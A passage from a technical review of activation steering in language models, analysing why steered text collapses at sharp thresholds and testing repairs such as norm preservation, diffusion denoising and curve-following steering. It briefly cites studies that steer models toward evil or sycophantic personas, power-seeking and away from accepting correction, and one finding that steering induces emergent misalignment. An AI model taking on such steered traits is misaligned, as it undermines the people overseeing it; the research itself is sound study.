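Jones also steered along the output direction of a single MLP neuron, the one most specific to philosophical text in its layer. This is the same as raising or lowering the neuron's activation by a fixed amount at every token. The largest change was 37.4, while the neuron's average activation on philosophical texts was 0.27.

| Steering direction | Share of settings that were chaotic |
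|---|---|
| Single neuron | 9.9% |
| Difference of means, philosophy | 6.8% |
| Three random directions | 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5% |

The pushes covered the same range of lengths, up to 12% of the average activation. The frequency of chaos for the neuron fell within the range for the random directions, so the neuron's link to philosophy didn't make chaos noticeably more or less common. The direction did affect which words the loop repeated.

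#### How the loop differs from ordinary generation

In ordinary generation, the model picks one token and discards the other probabilities, so a small difference matters only if it changes the chosen token. In Jones's loop, every small difference carries over to the next step. The model also always reads the same prompt and one vector, so its output never accumulates in the context and induction heads have no repeated output to continue. The loops Jones found therefore don't need the copying of repeated text that stabilizes loops in ordinary generation.

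The set-up also causes some repetition, with or without steering. As T approaches zero, the loop feeds back only the most likely token, and the next token depends only on the current one. Because the vocabulary is finite, a token must eventually recur, and the tokens that followed it then repeat.

An unsteered 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was chaotic at more temperatures when it had a longer context. It was chaotic at about a third of the temperatures tested with only the last vector as input, and at more than four fifths with the last 8 or 16 vectors.

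Jones also reports that, during ordinary generation in the same 7-billion-parameter model, the largest push that kept multiplication accuracy within five percentage points was 1% of the residual stream's average length. Liu's models stopped writing coherent text only at far higher doses, so exact calculation can fail long before fluency does. But the true relative dose may be above 1% if the average includes the very long activation at the first position.

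Chaos in the continuous loop doesn't seem to predict errors in ordinary answers. Slight steering switched the loop between chaotic and non-chaotic for 508 of 1,000 multiplication prompts. Accuracy was 0.36 percentage points higher when the loop was chaotic, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 1.08.

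## Why the breakdown comes at a sharp threshold

Steering rotates activations, opens gates and shifts attention weights gradually as it gets stronger, yet a small increase in strength often turns usable text into broken text. The sudden change could happen inside the network, in the choice of a single token, over the course of an answer, or only in the way researchers score the text.

### How sharp the threshold is

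Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards longer or shorter reasoning. They ran each model with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and repeated every run five times with fresh samples of prompts and contrasting texts. The steering vector came from pairs of wordy and terse answers and had norm one. During generation, they added it to the last token position at a middle layer. They counted an answer as a failure if it reached 2,048 tokens without ending or was highly repetitive, and calculated the median length from the remaining answers.

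Steering towards longer answers increased their length gradually at first. In the Qwen model, the median answer grew from 203 tokens to 258 as the coefficient rose from 0 to 40. At higher coefficients, some answers ran on towards the length limit, and eventually all of them failed. Steering towards shorter answers hardly worked. It cut lengths by 12% to 30% at best, and stronger steering made the models stop immediately and output nothing.

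| Model | Best shortening | Coefficients with almost no failures | Average activation length | Relative dose at the edge of that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | −40 to 40 | 267 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | −200 to 200 | 403 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | −4 to 4 | 10.4 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | −6 to 8 | 9.4 | 0.64 and 0.85 |

Bhandari and Wade call the collapse discontinuous, but they tested too few coefficients to show how narrow a range it happens over, with only about ten prompts at each. The Qwen model had almost no failures at a coefficient of 40 and began to fail at 60, a 50% increase. For Gemma, the step from 200 to 250 is a 25% increase. A decline spread over the whole gap between two tested coefficients would still look sudden on their plots.

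Weight precision had little effect on the shape of the curves or the coefficients at which they collapsed, even for Mistral, which solved 54.5% of arithmetic problems without steering at 16 bits but only 36.5% at 4 bits. Making a model worse in general doesn't seem to lower its threshold much, and the threshold doesn't seem to depend on fine detail in the weights.

The direction of steering matters more. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen and a Llama model towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, and had another model score the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. For every persona in both models, coherence fell in both directions, but earlier and more steeply when they amplified the persona than when they suppressed it.

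Pushes of +α and −α have the same length, so length alone can't explain the difference. Izawa and colleagues suggest that amplifying a persona moves the model away from the text it normally writes, while suppressing one moves it back towards neutral behaviour. The judge may also have contributed, because it counted hallucinations against coherence. One of the personas was a tendency to make up facts, so even a fluent answer in that persona would lose points.

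Standard benchmarks did not predict the collapse. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. Perplexity in the Qwen model worsened about equally in both steering directions. Scores on a test of instruction following declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at smaller coefficients.

Bhandari and Wade found a likely reason for MMLU's stability. The model answers each question in a single pass, so steering only the last position applies the steering vector once. Accuracy stayed flat at every coefficient they tried when they steered only that position, but fell from 80% to 36% when they steered all positions. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response, so a one-letter answer may also have received very little steering.

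### Rotation past a fixed angle

Later layers receive normalized activations, so steering rotates their input towards the steering vector v. Text might break down once the angle between the activation and v is small enough. If so, the threshold angle should be the same for different vectors and prompts.

Liu tested this with the output directions of single MLP neurons, choosing 24 at random in each of six models, and later added two more models. Liu counted output as collapsed when too few of its two-word sequences were distinct. The average collapse dose ranged from 1.37 to 1.65 across the five Qwen and Llama models, and was 1.38 in a Phi model, 1.79 in a Mistral model and 0.31 in Gemma 3 4B. For perpendicular vectors, a dose of 1.5 is a rotation of 56 degrees and a dose of 0.31 is a rotation of 17 degrees.

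The standard deviation across individual neurons was about a third of the average in the Qwen and Llama models. With an average of 1.5, a typical neuron falls between 1.0 and 2.0, or between 45 and 63 degrees.

When Liu plotted coherence against dose, coherence dropped sharply at a different dose in each model. The drops lined up after Liu divided each model's doses by that model's average collapse dose, but this division would line up any set of drops. The rescaled plot shows that the declines are about equally steep, not that the models share a threshold.

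#### Why Gemma breaks so early

Liu's explanation for Gemma is that a single coordinate accounts for nearly all of the activation's length. The measure is the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of coordinates that share the squared length:

```
participation ratio = (Σ x²)² / Σ x⁴
```

The ratio was 1.1 in the Gemma model and between 5.4 and 184 in the others. Models with a higher ratio tended to collapse at a higher dose, but the correlation across the eight models (0.67) was not statistically significant.

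A short calculation makes the explanation more plausible. With a ratio of 1.1, the largest coordinate holds about 95% of the squared length, so the other coordinates together have only about 0.22 times the total length. A push of 0.31 times the total length is then 1.4 times the length of those other coordinates, which is close to the collapse doses of the other models. If the later layers rely mainly on those coordinates, Gemma is much less of an exception than it looks. The calculation also fits Phi, which has a fairly low ratio of 5.4 but isn't fragile. Even if one coordinate dominated in Phi, the others would still have at least three quarters of the total length.

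#### The test on new neurons

Before steering with fifteen more neurons, Liu also predicted the cosine with v at which each would make the output collapse, and whether each had an "open" window, meaning that it could change the model's behaviour at a dose below the collapse.

The predicted cosines were off by 0.14 on average (95% interval 0.09 to 0.23), and by about 0.07 for neurons in the first four fifths of the network. The open-or-closed predictions were right for eleven of the fifteen windows. Guessing "open" every time would have been right for ten.

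One extra correct answer is almost no evidence. The error of 0.14 is stronger evidence, but the cosine changes slowly at high doses, so that error covers a wide range of doses. If the true collapse dose is 1.5, the cosine is 0.83, and an error of 0.14 in either direction corresponds to doses of about 0.95 and 4.0. An error of 0.07 corresponds to about 1.2 and 2.1.

The prediction is also less specific to each neuron than it may seem. Liu predicts the collapse dose by dividing the activation's length by the length of the neuron's output direction and multiplying the result by a constant for the model family. Both lengths cancel when we convert the dose to a cosine, leaving the family's typical collapse angle, adjusted for depth. The test therefore supports the modest claim that neurons in the same model family tend to cause collapse at roughly similar angles. It doesn't show that we could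 predict the threshold of a new family.

#### Other directions, other angles

The threshold varies more across different kinds of vector. Steering with single neurons broke Llama 3.1 8B at an average dose of 1.46, but failures under length steering began somewhere above 0.64 in one direction and 0.85 in the other. Mistral had the highest threshold in Liu's experiments but one of the lower ones in the table above. The comparison is rough because the layers and definitions of failure differed. Qwen's figure of 0.15 may also be too low if the average activation length includes the first few positions.

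Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim provide a cleaner comparison, because they rotated activations without changing their length. They first tried to use one threshold for all directions, but abandoned it because the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive crossed it at very small angles. Sensitivity, measured by the change in next-token probabilities, differed between directions by a factor of up to about 70. They measured how strongly the model responds, not when its text breaks down, but differences this large would make a common breakdown angle surprising.

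Even if breakdown occurred at a common angle, that would not explain why it is so sudden. Near a dose of 1.5, a 10% increase raises the cosine only from 0.83 to 0.86, so some later step would still have to turn this small change into a sudden failure.

### A boundary between stable regions

Stable regions could produce that step, since a slightly larger push at the edge of one greatly changes the output of later layers. If so, activations near the end of the network should jump at the same steering strength at which the text breaks down.

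Janiak and colleagues measured such jumps on a much finer scale than the steering studies, taking 50 steps between one prompt's activation and another's. In untrained models, the output changed almost in proportion to the distance moved. The jump became steeper as training went on, and it was steeper in larger models. In one Qwen2 model, the jump was smoother but still clear when they intervened after layer 7 instead of layer 1.

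If boundaries cause the breakdown, then larger and better-trained models should have sharper thresholds, and steering at later layers should make the decline more gradual. Researchers could test both predictions on existing models and training checkpoints.

However, crossing a boundary does not always break the model. Janiak and colleagues' paths end at the activation of another ordinary prompt, where the model makes sensible predictions. Liu's experiments include similar cases under steering. One neuron in a Qwen model switches the model's answers from English to Chinese, and one in a Llama model makes it multiply when asked to add. Both switches happened suddenly, at cosines of about 0.3 to 0.4 (doses of roughly 0.3 to 0.4), while the output did not collapse until a cosine of about 0.84 (a dose of roughly 1.5). For each of these neurons, Liu tested ten random neurons from the same layer,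 and none caused the switch.

A boundary can explain why the model's behaviour changes suddenly, but not why the new behaviour is bad. Steering may push the activations into a region where the model predicts poorly. Or the activations at different positions may cross the boundary at different steering strengths, so that neighbouring words no longer fit together.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Yet Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, and Bhandari and Wade found a cliff in the same model. The difference may come from the Gemma version or the method. If some Gemma models lack these regions and still break down suddenly, the boundaries between regions can't be the general cause of sudden breakdown.

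### A change in the top-ranked token

Output can also change suddenly when nothing inside the network does. If a program always picks the most likely token, the text depends only on which logit is highest. Suppose token A leads token B by m, and each unit of the coefficient reduces the lead by k:

```
y_A − y_B = m − kα        B overtakes A at α = m/k
```

The logits change linearly with α, but under greedy decoding the chosen token switches all at once. Sampling makes the switch more gradual. With m = 10, k = 1 and a temperature of 1, B's share of the two tokens' combined probability rises from 10% to 90% as α goes from 7.8 to 12.2. At a temperature of 0.2, the same rise happens between α = 9.6 and α = 10.4. If this explanation is right, lowering the temperature should sharpen the threshold.

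This explanation fits the empty outputs well, because an output is empty whenever the model picks the end token first. It could also explain why answers got only slightly shorter before outputs became empty. At weaker strengths, the model would pick the end token only where the answer could plausibly stop, such as after a complete step of reasoning. Bhandari and Wade did not report the end token's logit, so this is an inference.

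*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the logit of a similar token, the one that ends a model's private reasoning. Steering towards longer reasoning lowered this token's logit and raised the logits of words associated with complex reasoning. But scaling only the end-of-reasoning logit made the models unstable, with overlong answers in some cases and decoding errors in others. Steering for length therefore seems to do more than change one token's logit.

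The strongest evidence that a single word can cause the breakdown comes from *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steered Gemma and Llama models towards using analogies. At steering coefficients above 2, the models often repeated "Imagine" over and over. The steering vector had a sizeable component along that word's row in the unembedding matrix. Removing the components along such words stopped the repetition, and the vector still produced analogies, though it was only 1% to 5% shorter. So small a change would barely alter the angle, so the threshold for this vector seems to have depended on a few words.

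The same explanation is less convincing for scrambled text, in which no single word takes over. Each position in an answer has its own leading token, with its own margin over the alternatives, so words should go wrong one by one as the steering strength increases. For the whole answer to fail at once, early mistakes would have to cause later ones.

### Errors that build up over an answer

Suppose each token has a probability e of derailing the answer, and that a derailed answer never recovers. The share of answers still intact after n tokens is

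```
intact = (1 − e)^n
```

| Failure rate per token | Intact after 30 tokens | Intact after 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 22% |
| 2% | 55% | 0.2% |

If the share of bad tokens rises from 0.1% to 2%, 300-token answers go from mostly good to almost all bad, even though at least 98% of individual tokens are still fine. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) suggests a similar explanation for why scores on multi-step puzzles stay near zero until models reach a certain amount of training, then jump.

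Compounding moves the threshold more than it sharpens it. Half of all 30-token answers fail when the per-token failure rate e is 2.3%, but for 300-token answers this happens at only 0.23%, so longer answers should break down at a lower dose. If steering raises the log-odds of a per-token failure in proportion to the dose, going from 90% of answers intact to 10% takes a rise of about 3.1 in those log-odds for both lengths, compared with 4.4 for a single token. The breakdown looks sudden mostly because a rise in e from 0.1% to 2% is easy to overlook.

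#### Are the assumptions realistic?

The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to fail, independently of the others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that a few decision points determine whether a long answer succeeds. If only 30 tokens in a 300-token answer could derail it, a 2% failure rate at each of those tokens would leave 55% of answers intact, compared with 0.2% if all 300 tokens had that failure rate.

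Errors can also make further errors more likely, because the model has to continue from flawed text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes this effect, known as exposure bias. In unsteered models, *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that the extra errors from exposure bias grow almost in proportion to the length of the text, and that always picking the most likely token led to over 70% more errors. Perplexity on existing text doesn't measure this effect, because the model never continues from its own mistakes.

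Models sometimes recover from these failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes an unsteered model that spent more than 14,000 tokens mostly repeating itself, then stopped and gave a sensible reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer while the steering was still on.

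This happened in only 3.8% of its answers, and in fewer than 1% for four smaller models, so it can't prevent many failures. But the study counted only explicit restarts. Recovery was most common at a medium strength, and at higher strengths the text degraded into repetition. If failures become more frequent at the same strengths where recovery becomes harder, the threshold will be sharper than the formula suggests.

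#### Evidence from the timing of failures

A threshold can depend heavily on the length of the answer, as it does for Liu's language neuron. At a cosine of 0.20, it took 96 tokens for half of the prompts to switch to Chinese. At 0.28, half had switched by the first token. A researcher who read ten tokens of each answer would therefore put the threshold higher than one who read a hundred. If the chance of switching at each cosine were the same for every token, it would have to rise from 0.7% to at least 50% while the dose rises only from 0.20 to 0.29.

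This is a change of language rather than a breakdown, and not every switch behaves this way. With the arithmetic neuron, the wrong answer first appeared at the eighth token, and larger doses did not make it appear sooner. Liu concludes that this switch takes several tokens to develop. The model may also not reach the result of the calculation before that token.

Compounding may explain the run-on answers that Bhandari and Wade found with length steering, since every additional token is another chance to enter a loop, but it can't explain their empty outputs, which fail at the first token. The two failures may therefore have different causes. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, also found a lot of repetition in longer outputs. They steered conversations of five or ten turns towards honesty or compassion,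 and adding the same vector at every steered token led to repetition within and across turns.

### A pass-or-fail measure

Quality could also decline smoothly while the measure drops suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. Each answer has an underlying score Z, but the researcher reports only how often it exceeds a cutoff τ:

```
reported score = Pr[ Z > τ ]
```

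Suppose average coherence falls steadily from 100 to 0 as the coefficient rises from 0 to 10, and an answer passes if it scores above 50. If scores at the same coefficient have a standard deviation of 5, the pass rate falls from 90% to 10% between coefficients of 4.4 and 5.6. If the standard deviation is 20, that drop stretches from 2.4 to 7.6. A cutoff therefore makes a steady decline look like a sharp threshold only when answers at the same coefficient have similar coherence scores.

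Some studies apply two cutoffs, one for whether a turn counts as coherent and one for the share of turns that must be coherent. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a dose passes the coherence test if at least 75% of the generated turns count as coherent. This is a reasonable way to choose a dose, but a fall from 76% to 74% would turn a pass into a failure.

Bhandari and Wade found a related problem in their own method. They had planned to compare models at the coefficient that gave a set fraction of the maximum effect. But when every answer failed, the method recorded a length of zero, which in three of the four models was the largest change from normal. As a result, the coefficient for half the maximum effect fell where the model abruptly breaks down in all 60 runs. They fixed this by excluding any coefficient at which more than 10% of answers failed.

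#### Does the cliff survive a continuous score?

Researchers have had the same argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarizes the claim by Schaeffer and colleagues that discontinuous measures produce these jumps. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found a tipping point after replacing accuracy with two continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that results from models differing only in their random starting point still formed separate clusters under a continuous score. These studies are about training, so they don't settle the question for steering, but they do show that a cutoff in the measure isn't always the cause of a sudden change.

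Steering experiments support the same conclusion. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used a coherence cutoff of 50 out of 100, and only 4 of 313 answers passed at a steering coefficient of 5. Average coherence also fell, from 94 at a coefficient of 1 to 4 at a coefficient of 5, so the collapse was not an artifact of the cutoff. However, these two averages don't show how suddenly coherence fell between those coefficients. Izawa and colleagues' coherence curves are better evidence of a sharp drop because they plot the average score and still fall steeply.

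Empty outputs are the clearest exception to this explanation, because an empty answer differs from a two-hundred-token one on any measure. The explanation is more plausible for gradual damage, such as answers that become a little more repetitive with each increase in steering strength until they fail a fixed test.

### What averages hide

Most of these curves are averages over many prompts, which can make a sudden breakdown look gradual. Suppose each prompt gives good text up to its own threshold and broken text above it, and the thresholds are normally distributed around a coefficient of 10 with a standard deviation of 3. The share of prompts that give good text then falls from 90% to 10% as the coefficient rises from 6.2 to 13.8. The width of that range reflects how much the thresholds vary between prompts, not how suddenly any one prompt fails.

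With a continuous score, averaging can't make gradual failures look sharp, because an average can't fall faster than the steepest curve in it. So if an average drops sharply, individual prompts fail at least as sharply, and at nearly the same dose. This applies to Bhandari and Wade's results, within the limits of their widely spaced coefficients.

McKenzie and colleagues found that thresholds also vary between steering vectors. They therefore set the strength separately for each one, so that the average first attempt scored 30 out of 100. A single strength for all vectors was too high for some and too low for others, and the share of answers with a restart peaked at 2.7%, compared with 7.4% when they adjusted the strength for each vector.

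One solution is to measure sharpness before averaging. Janiak and colleagues took the steepest slope of each path and then the median of those slopes, so the result didn't depend on where each jump came. Another solution is to line up the curves at their thresholds before averaging them. But lining up noisy curves at their largest drop makes a cliff appear even when there is none. To avoid this, researchers should find each threshold with one set of samples and measure the slope with another.

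### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would steer one model with several vectors, increase the steering strength in steps of about 1% near the threshold, and keep the results for each prompt separate. At each strength, the model would generate text freely in one run and predict each next token of the answer it gave without steering in another. In the second run, its mistakes under steering would never enter the text it predicts from.

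| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fixed angle | Different vectors and prompts reach the threshold at the same angle |
| Boundary | Late activations jump at the dose where the text fails |
| Top-ranked token | Late activations and logits change smoothly, and the text fails when one token overtakes another |
| Compounding | Predictions on the fixed answer worsen smoothly, and longer answers fail at lower doses |
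| Pass-or-fail measure | A continuous score for each answer declines smoothly |

Two effects could combine to produce the sharp breakdown. Crossing a boundary could make a new token the most likely one, and that token could then derail the rest of the answer. To test this, researchers could steer just above the threshold and replace the first wrong token with the one the unsteered model would have chosen. If the rest of the answer then came out normally, that one token would have been enough to break it. If the model went wrong again at the next position, steering would be damaging each prediction directly.

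## What repairs reveal about the cause

Several methods try to keep text fluent under strong steering by correcting a suspected fault, such as an activation that is too large in norm or that no ordinary text would produce. Each method also tests whether that fault causes the breakdown. If it does, correcting it should let the model write coherent text at a stronger steering effect than before.

### Comparing at equal effect

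The comparison has to hold the steering effect fixed, because a repair can improve fluency just by weakening the steering. In the summaries that Braun and colleagues steered towards simpler language, a method that only halved the steering strength would raise fluency at a coefficient of 2 from 0.45 to 0.93, the value for a coefficient of 1. We would learn nothing from that improvement about why the text broke down.

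Checking that the effect did not shrink can't distinguish a repair from a weaker push. Halving the push in this example would also raise simplicity, from 0.84 to 0.92, because a coefficient of 2 is past the peak. A fair test therefore compares steering with and without the repair at many strengths, plotting fluency against the concept score. A real repair gives higher fluency at the same concept score, while halving the push only moves points along the same curve. SKOP, the attention repair, came close to this standard by keeping over 95% of the steering effect.

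Even a better tradeoff curve can mislead us about the cause if the repair improves it by steering only some of the text. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier at each layer to recognize undesired content, such as toxic text, and multiplied the push at each token by the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1. This improved the tradeoff between reducing toxicity and preserving general ability because the method barely steers ordinary inputs. The improvement is useful in practice, but it doesn't explain what a strong push does to the text that is steered.

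Steering less also weakens the intended effect more on some tasks than on others. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered a random share of the tokens in Gemma 2 2B. On a toxicity task, perplexity and repetition fell as they steered fewer tokens, and steering half the tokens reduced toxicity by 0.24, compared with 0.26 for nine tenths. But when they steered towards fear, going from nine tenths to half cut the effect from 0.25 to 0.11.

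### Restoring the length

Norm-preserving steering adds the vector and then scales the result back to the activation's original length:

```
h ← ‖h‖ · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖
```

The method assumes that concepts depend on an activation's direction and not on its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* supports this. In seven models, linear classifiers recognized concepts about as well after the researchers scaled every activation to length one as they did before. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% before scaling and 92.4% after. A classifier given only the length scored 53.4%, close to chance.

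Eshraghi and colleagues switched norm preservation on and off in Gemma 2 2B, together with two other safeguards. With all three on, perplexity fell from about 82 to 30, and repeated three- and four-token sequences became about a third as common. These improvements can't be attributed to norm preservation alone. One of the other safeguards was a repetition penalty, which makes tokens the model has already used less likely, so it would reduce repetition even if activation length had nothing to do with the problem. The other kept the activation's projection on v within fixed limits, which can weaken the steering, so the effect on toxicity may have differed between conditions even though the coefficient was the same.

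Eshraghi and colleagues kept these safeguards on in their main experiments, and the breakdown still occurred. Perplexity was stable at small coefficients but rose sharply at larger ones, along with repetition.

#### Separating length from angle

The angle-norm study isolates the effect of length more cleanly. At each token, the researchers rotated the activation until its cosine with v reached a chosen value, then set its length separately. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets. The second column gives the dose at which ordinary steering would produce the same cosine if v were perpendicular to the original activation.

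| Cosine with v | Equivalent dose | 10% shorter | Original length | 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 263 | 152 | 84 |

At high cosines, longer activations did better, the opposite of what we would expect if excess length caused the damage. At a cosine of 0.7, the longest setting had the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs. The steering effect was also similar at the two lengths compared. At that cosine, steering improved the target behaviour by 3.5 percentage points at the original length and by 4.8 points at the longer one. Both gains were smaller than at a cosine of 0.5, where they were 6.7 and 7.3 points, so the benefit of steering had already peaked before 0.7.

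Length therefore matters, but changing it doesn't prevent the breakdown, since perplexity is still 84 times the normal level. The direction of the activation can also do damage by itself. In the rotation test described earlier, which kept the length and the cosine fixed, a turn of 0.2 radians (11 degrees) raised perplexity by about 22%.

Ordinary steering to a cosine of 0.7 makes a perpendicular activation 40% longer. Restoring the original length made little difference to perplexity when all tokens shared one coefficient. It made perplexity much worse when the researchers chose a separate coefficient for each token so that all tokens reached the same cosine, a result that is harder to explain. In another comparison, rotating every activation by the same angle did far more harm than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length, although both methods preserved length and had the same average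 cosine.

Steering the first token position may explain part of this. The activation there is very long, so steering with a fixed coefficient barely rotates it. Steering with a fixed angle rotates it as much as any other activation, and steering with a fixed cosine can too. If the researchers steered that position when they measured perplexity, the fixed-angle and fixed-cosine methods could have disrupted the attention sink that many heads rely on. Repeating the comparison without steering the first position would test this.

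### Restoring likelihood

Luo and colleagues, who trained a diffusion model on a billion activations, used it to make steered activations more like ordinary ones. At each steered position, the repair works as follows:

1. Add the steering vector as usual, giving h + αv.
2. Standardize the result by subtracting each coordinate's usual mean and dividing by its usual standard deviation. Call this z.
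3. Mix it equally with random noise ε, giving 0.5z + 0.5ε.
4. Ask the diffusion model which part of the mixture is noise, and remove a little of it. Repeat this over 20 steps until the estimated share of noise reaches zero.
5. Undo the standardization and return the activation to the language model.

The noise blurs the details of the steered activation, and the diffusion model replaces them with details typical of ordinary activations. In step 4, it predicts the difference u between the noise and the clean activation. Each step from noise level t to a lower level t' then applies

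```
z_t' = z_t + (t' − t) · u
```

Starting with more noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the original activation, including the steering.

We can calculate how much of the push survives if ordinary activations are normally distributed and the diffusion model has learned their distribution perfectly. In a direction where standardized activations have mean zero and standard deviation σ, with small enough steps, the result is

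```
(z + ε) · σ / √(σ² + 1)
```

The repair keeps 95% of the push along a direction with σ = 3, 71% with σ = 1, and only 29% with σ = 0.3, so it mostly removes changes in directions along which activations vary little. It can still leave an extreme activation far outside the usual range. A push of 32 standard deviations along a direction with σ = 1 would leave the activation about 23 standard deviations out. Real activations are not normally distributed, however, and the trained network may behave differently on inputs this extreme.

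#### The effect on fluency

Luo and colleagues tested the repair on 500 sparse-autoencoder features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They varied the steering strength with and without the repair, and another language model rated the text for concept and fluency. The repair improved the tradeoff between concept and fluency, so weaker steering can't explain the whole benefit. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the unrepaired model repeat a phrase about "the determination of the method". With the repair, the model wrote a sentence about following official testing methods.

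The repair produced a similar improvement for three personality traits in the chat version of the model. For the evil persona, the repaired model at a coefficient of 3 was as fluent as the unrepaired model at a coefficient of 2, and the repair gave higher concept scores at equal fluency. But both versions scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency at these settings, so the repair raised the coefficient at which the model broke down but did not prevent the breakdown.

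Steering a smaller Llama model towards positive sentiment worked better with diffusion models trained with more compute. The repair helped most at relative doses of 1 or more. Both findings fit the idea that strong steering does harm by producing unlikely activations. But a better-trained diffusion model also does less damage of its own, which could explain some of the improvement with training.

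The repair also changes several things at once, including the activation's length, its distance along v and its combination of features, so we can't tell which change helps. The random noise might disrupt loops directly, because a loop is most stable when the queries and keys repeat almost exactly.

A useful control would replace the diffusion model with a simpler denoiser that uses only the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. If it worked as well, the benefit wouldn't require the diffusion model to have learned a curved manifold. Adding noise of the same size without denoising would show whether randomness alone breaks loops.

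### Following the curve

Another repair is to steer along a curve fitted to the activations instead of in a straight line. This works well for the days of the week.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* also tested the idea in reverse by searching for activations that produced a natural sequence of outputs. These activations lay close to the fitted curve, so the success of steering along it doesn't depend only on how the curve was fitted.

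*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that following a curve also works better for number predictions that should follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line to shift the mean gave predictions far from any such distribution, while following a fitted curve kept them much closer. Leaving the curve does seem to distort the output in these narrow tasks, but distorted number predictions are a different problem from repetitive or incoherent text.

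#### Curveball steering

Raval and colleagues applied the idea to broader behaviours with Curveball steering, a method that uses kernel principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the straight directions along which data vary most. The kernel version they chose also includes products of two or three coordinates, so a straight line in its new coordinates corresponds to a curve in activation space.

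For each new token, the method converts the activation to these coordinates and moves it along the line between the averages of the two contrasting groups. It then converts the result back and adds back the part of the original activation that the coordinates could not represent.

On artificial data placed on spheres, the curved method's advantage over straight steering grew with curvature. On the most curved spheres, it stayed about three times closer to the surface. This shows that the method can follow a known curve, but it doesn't show that a language model's activations lie on a curve.

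The tests on language models used Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5 mini. The table shows the largest increase in the probability of the answer that matches each behaviour, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Seeking power | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Showing self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
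| Seeking wealth | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |

Results for open-ended text were mixed. In the Llama model, steering towards rudeness raised the judged score by 86 points with a straight push but by only 26 with a curved one. In the Phi model, the curved push raised the score by 100 points and the straight push by 61.

These scores measure how strongly the trait appears, not how fluent the text is, so they don't show whether following a curve delays the breakdown. The doses may also differ. Both methods use a direction of length one, but a step of one unit in the new coordinates can move the activation farther or less far than a step of one unit in activation space. The straight push changed Phi's answers by less than 3 points on every behaviour, possibly because it was too small. Comparing fluency at equal trait scores would be a better test.

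### Limiting the distance

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, instead limited how far steering can move an activation from a reference group. They recorded activations at the last token of prompts on which the model already showed the target behaviour. They reduced these to the main directions of variation, which together held 40% of the variance, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance ε that contained 95% of the group. At each token and chosen layer, the method then uses

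```
the largest α for which  D(P(h + αv)) ≤ ε
```

where P reduces the activation to those main directions and D is the distance from the group's average. The squared distance is quadratic in α, so a formula gives the answer directly. If no coefficient brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest. It skips layers where v separates the two groups of prompts poorly.

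They compared the method with steering at fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, an earlier method that raises the activation's projection on v to a target value. An effect of 1 means steering corrected every answer that had lacked the desired behaviour, and negative values mean it made answers worse. The table shows effect and perplexity on the open-ended refusal task.

| Model | Distance limit | Fixed coefficient of 1 | MERA |
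|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92, perplexity 7.9 | 0.93, perplexity 6.9 | 0.01, perplexity 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99, perplexity 4.4 | 0.98, perplexity 3.5 | 0.49, perplexity 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86, perplexity 5.4 | 0.75, perplexity 5.0 | −1.00, perplexity 27.5 |

The distance limit avoided the collapse that occurred with MERA, but partly because it steered less strongly. In the Gemma model, the average coefficient on this task was 0.12 with the limit and 0.28 with MERA. MERA was also at a disadvantage because Vogels and colleagues had set its target value using a different task, detecting spam in text messages.

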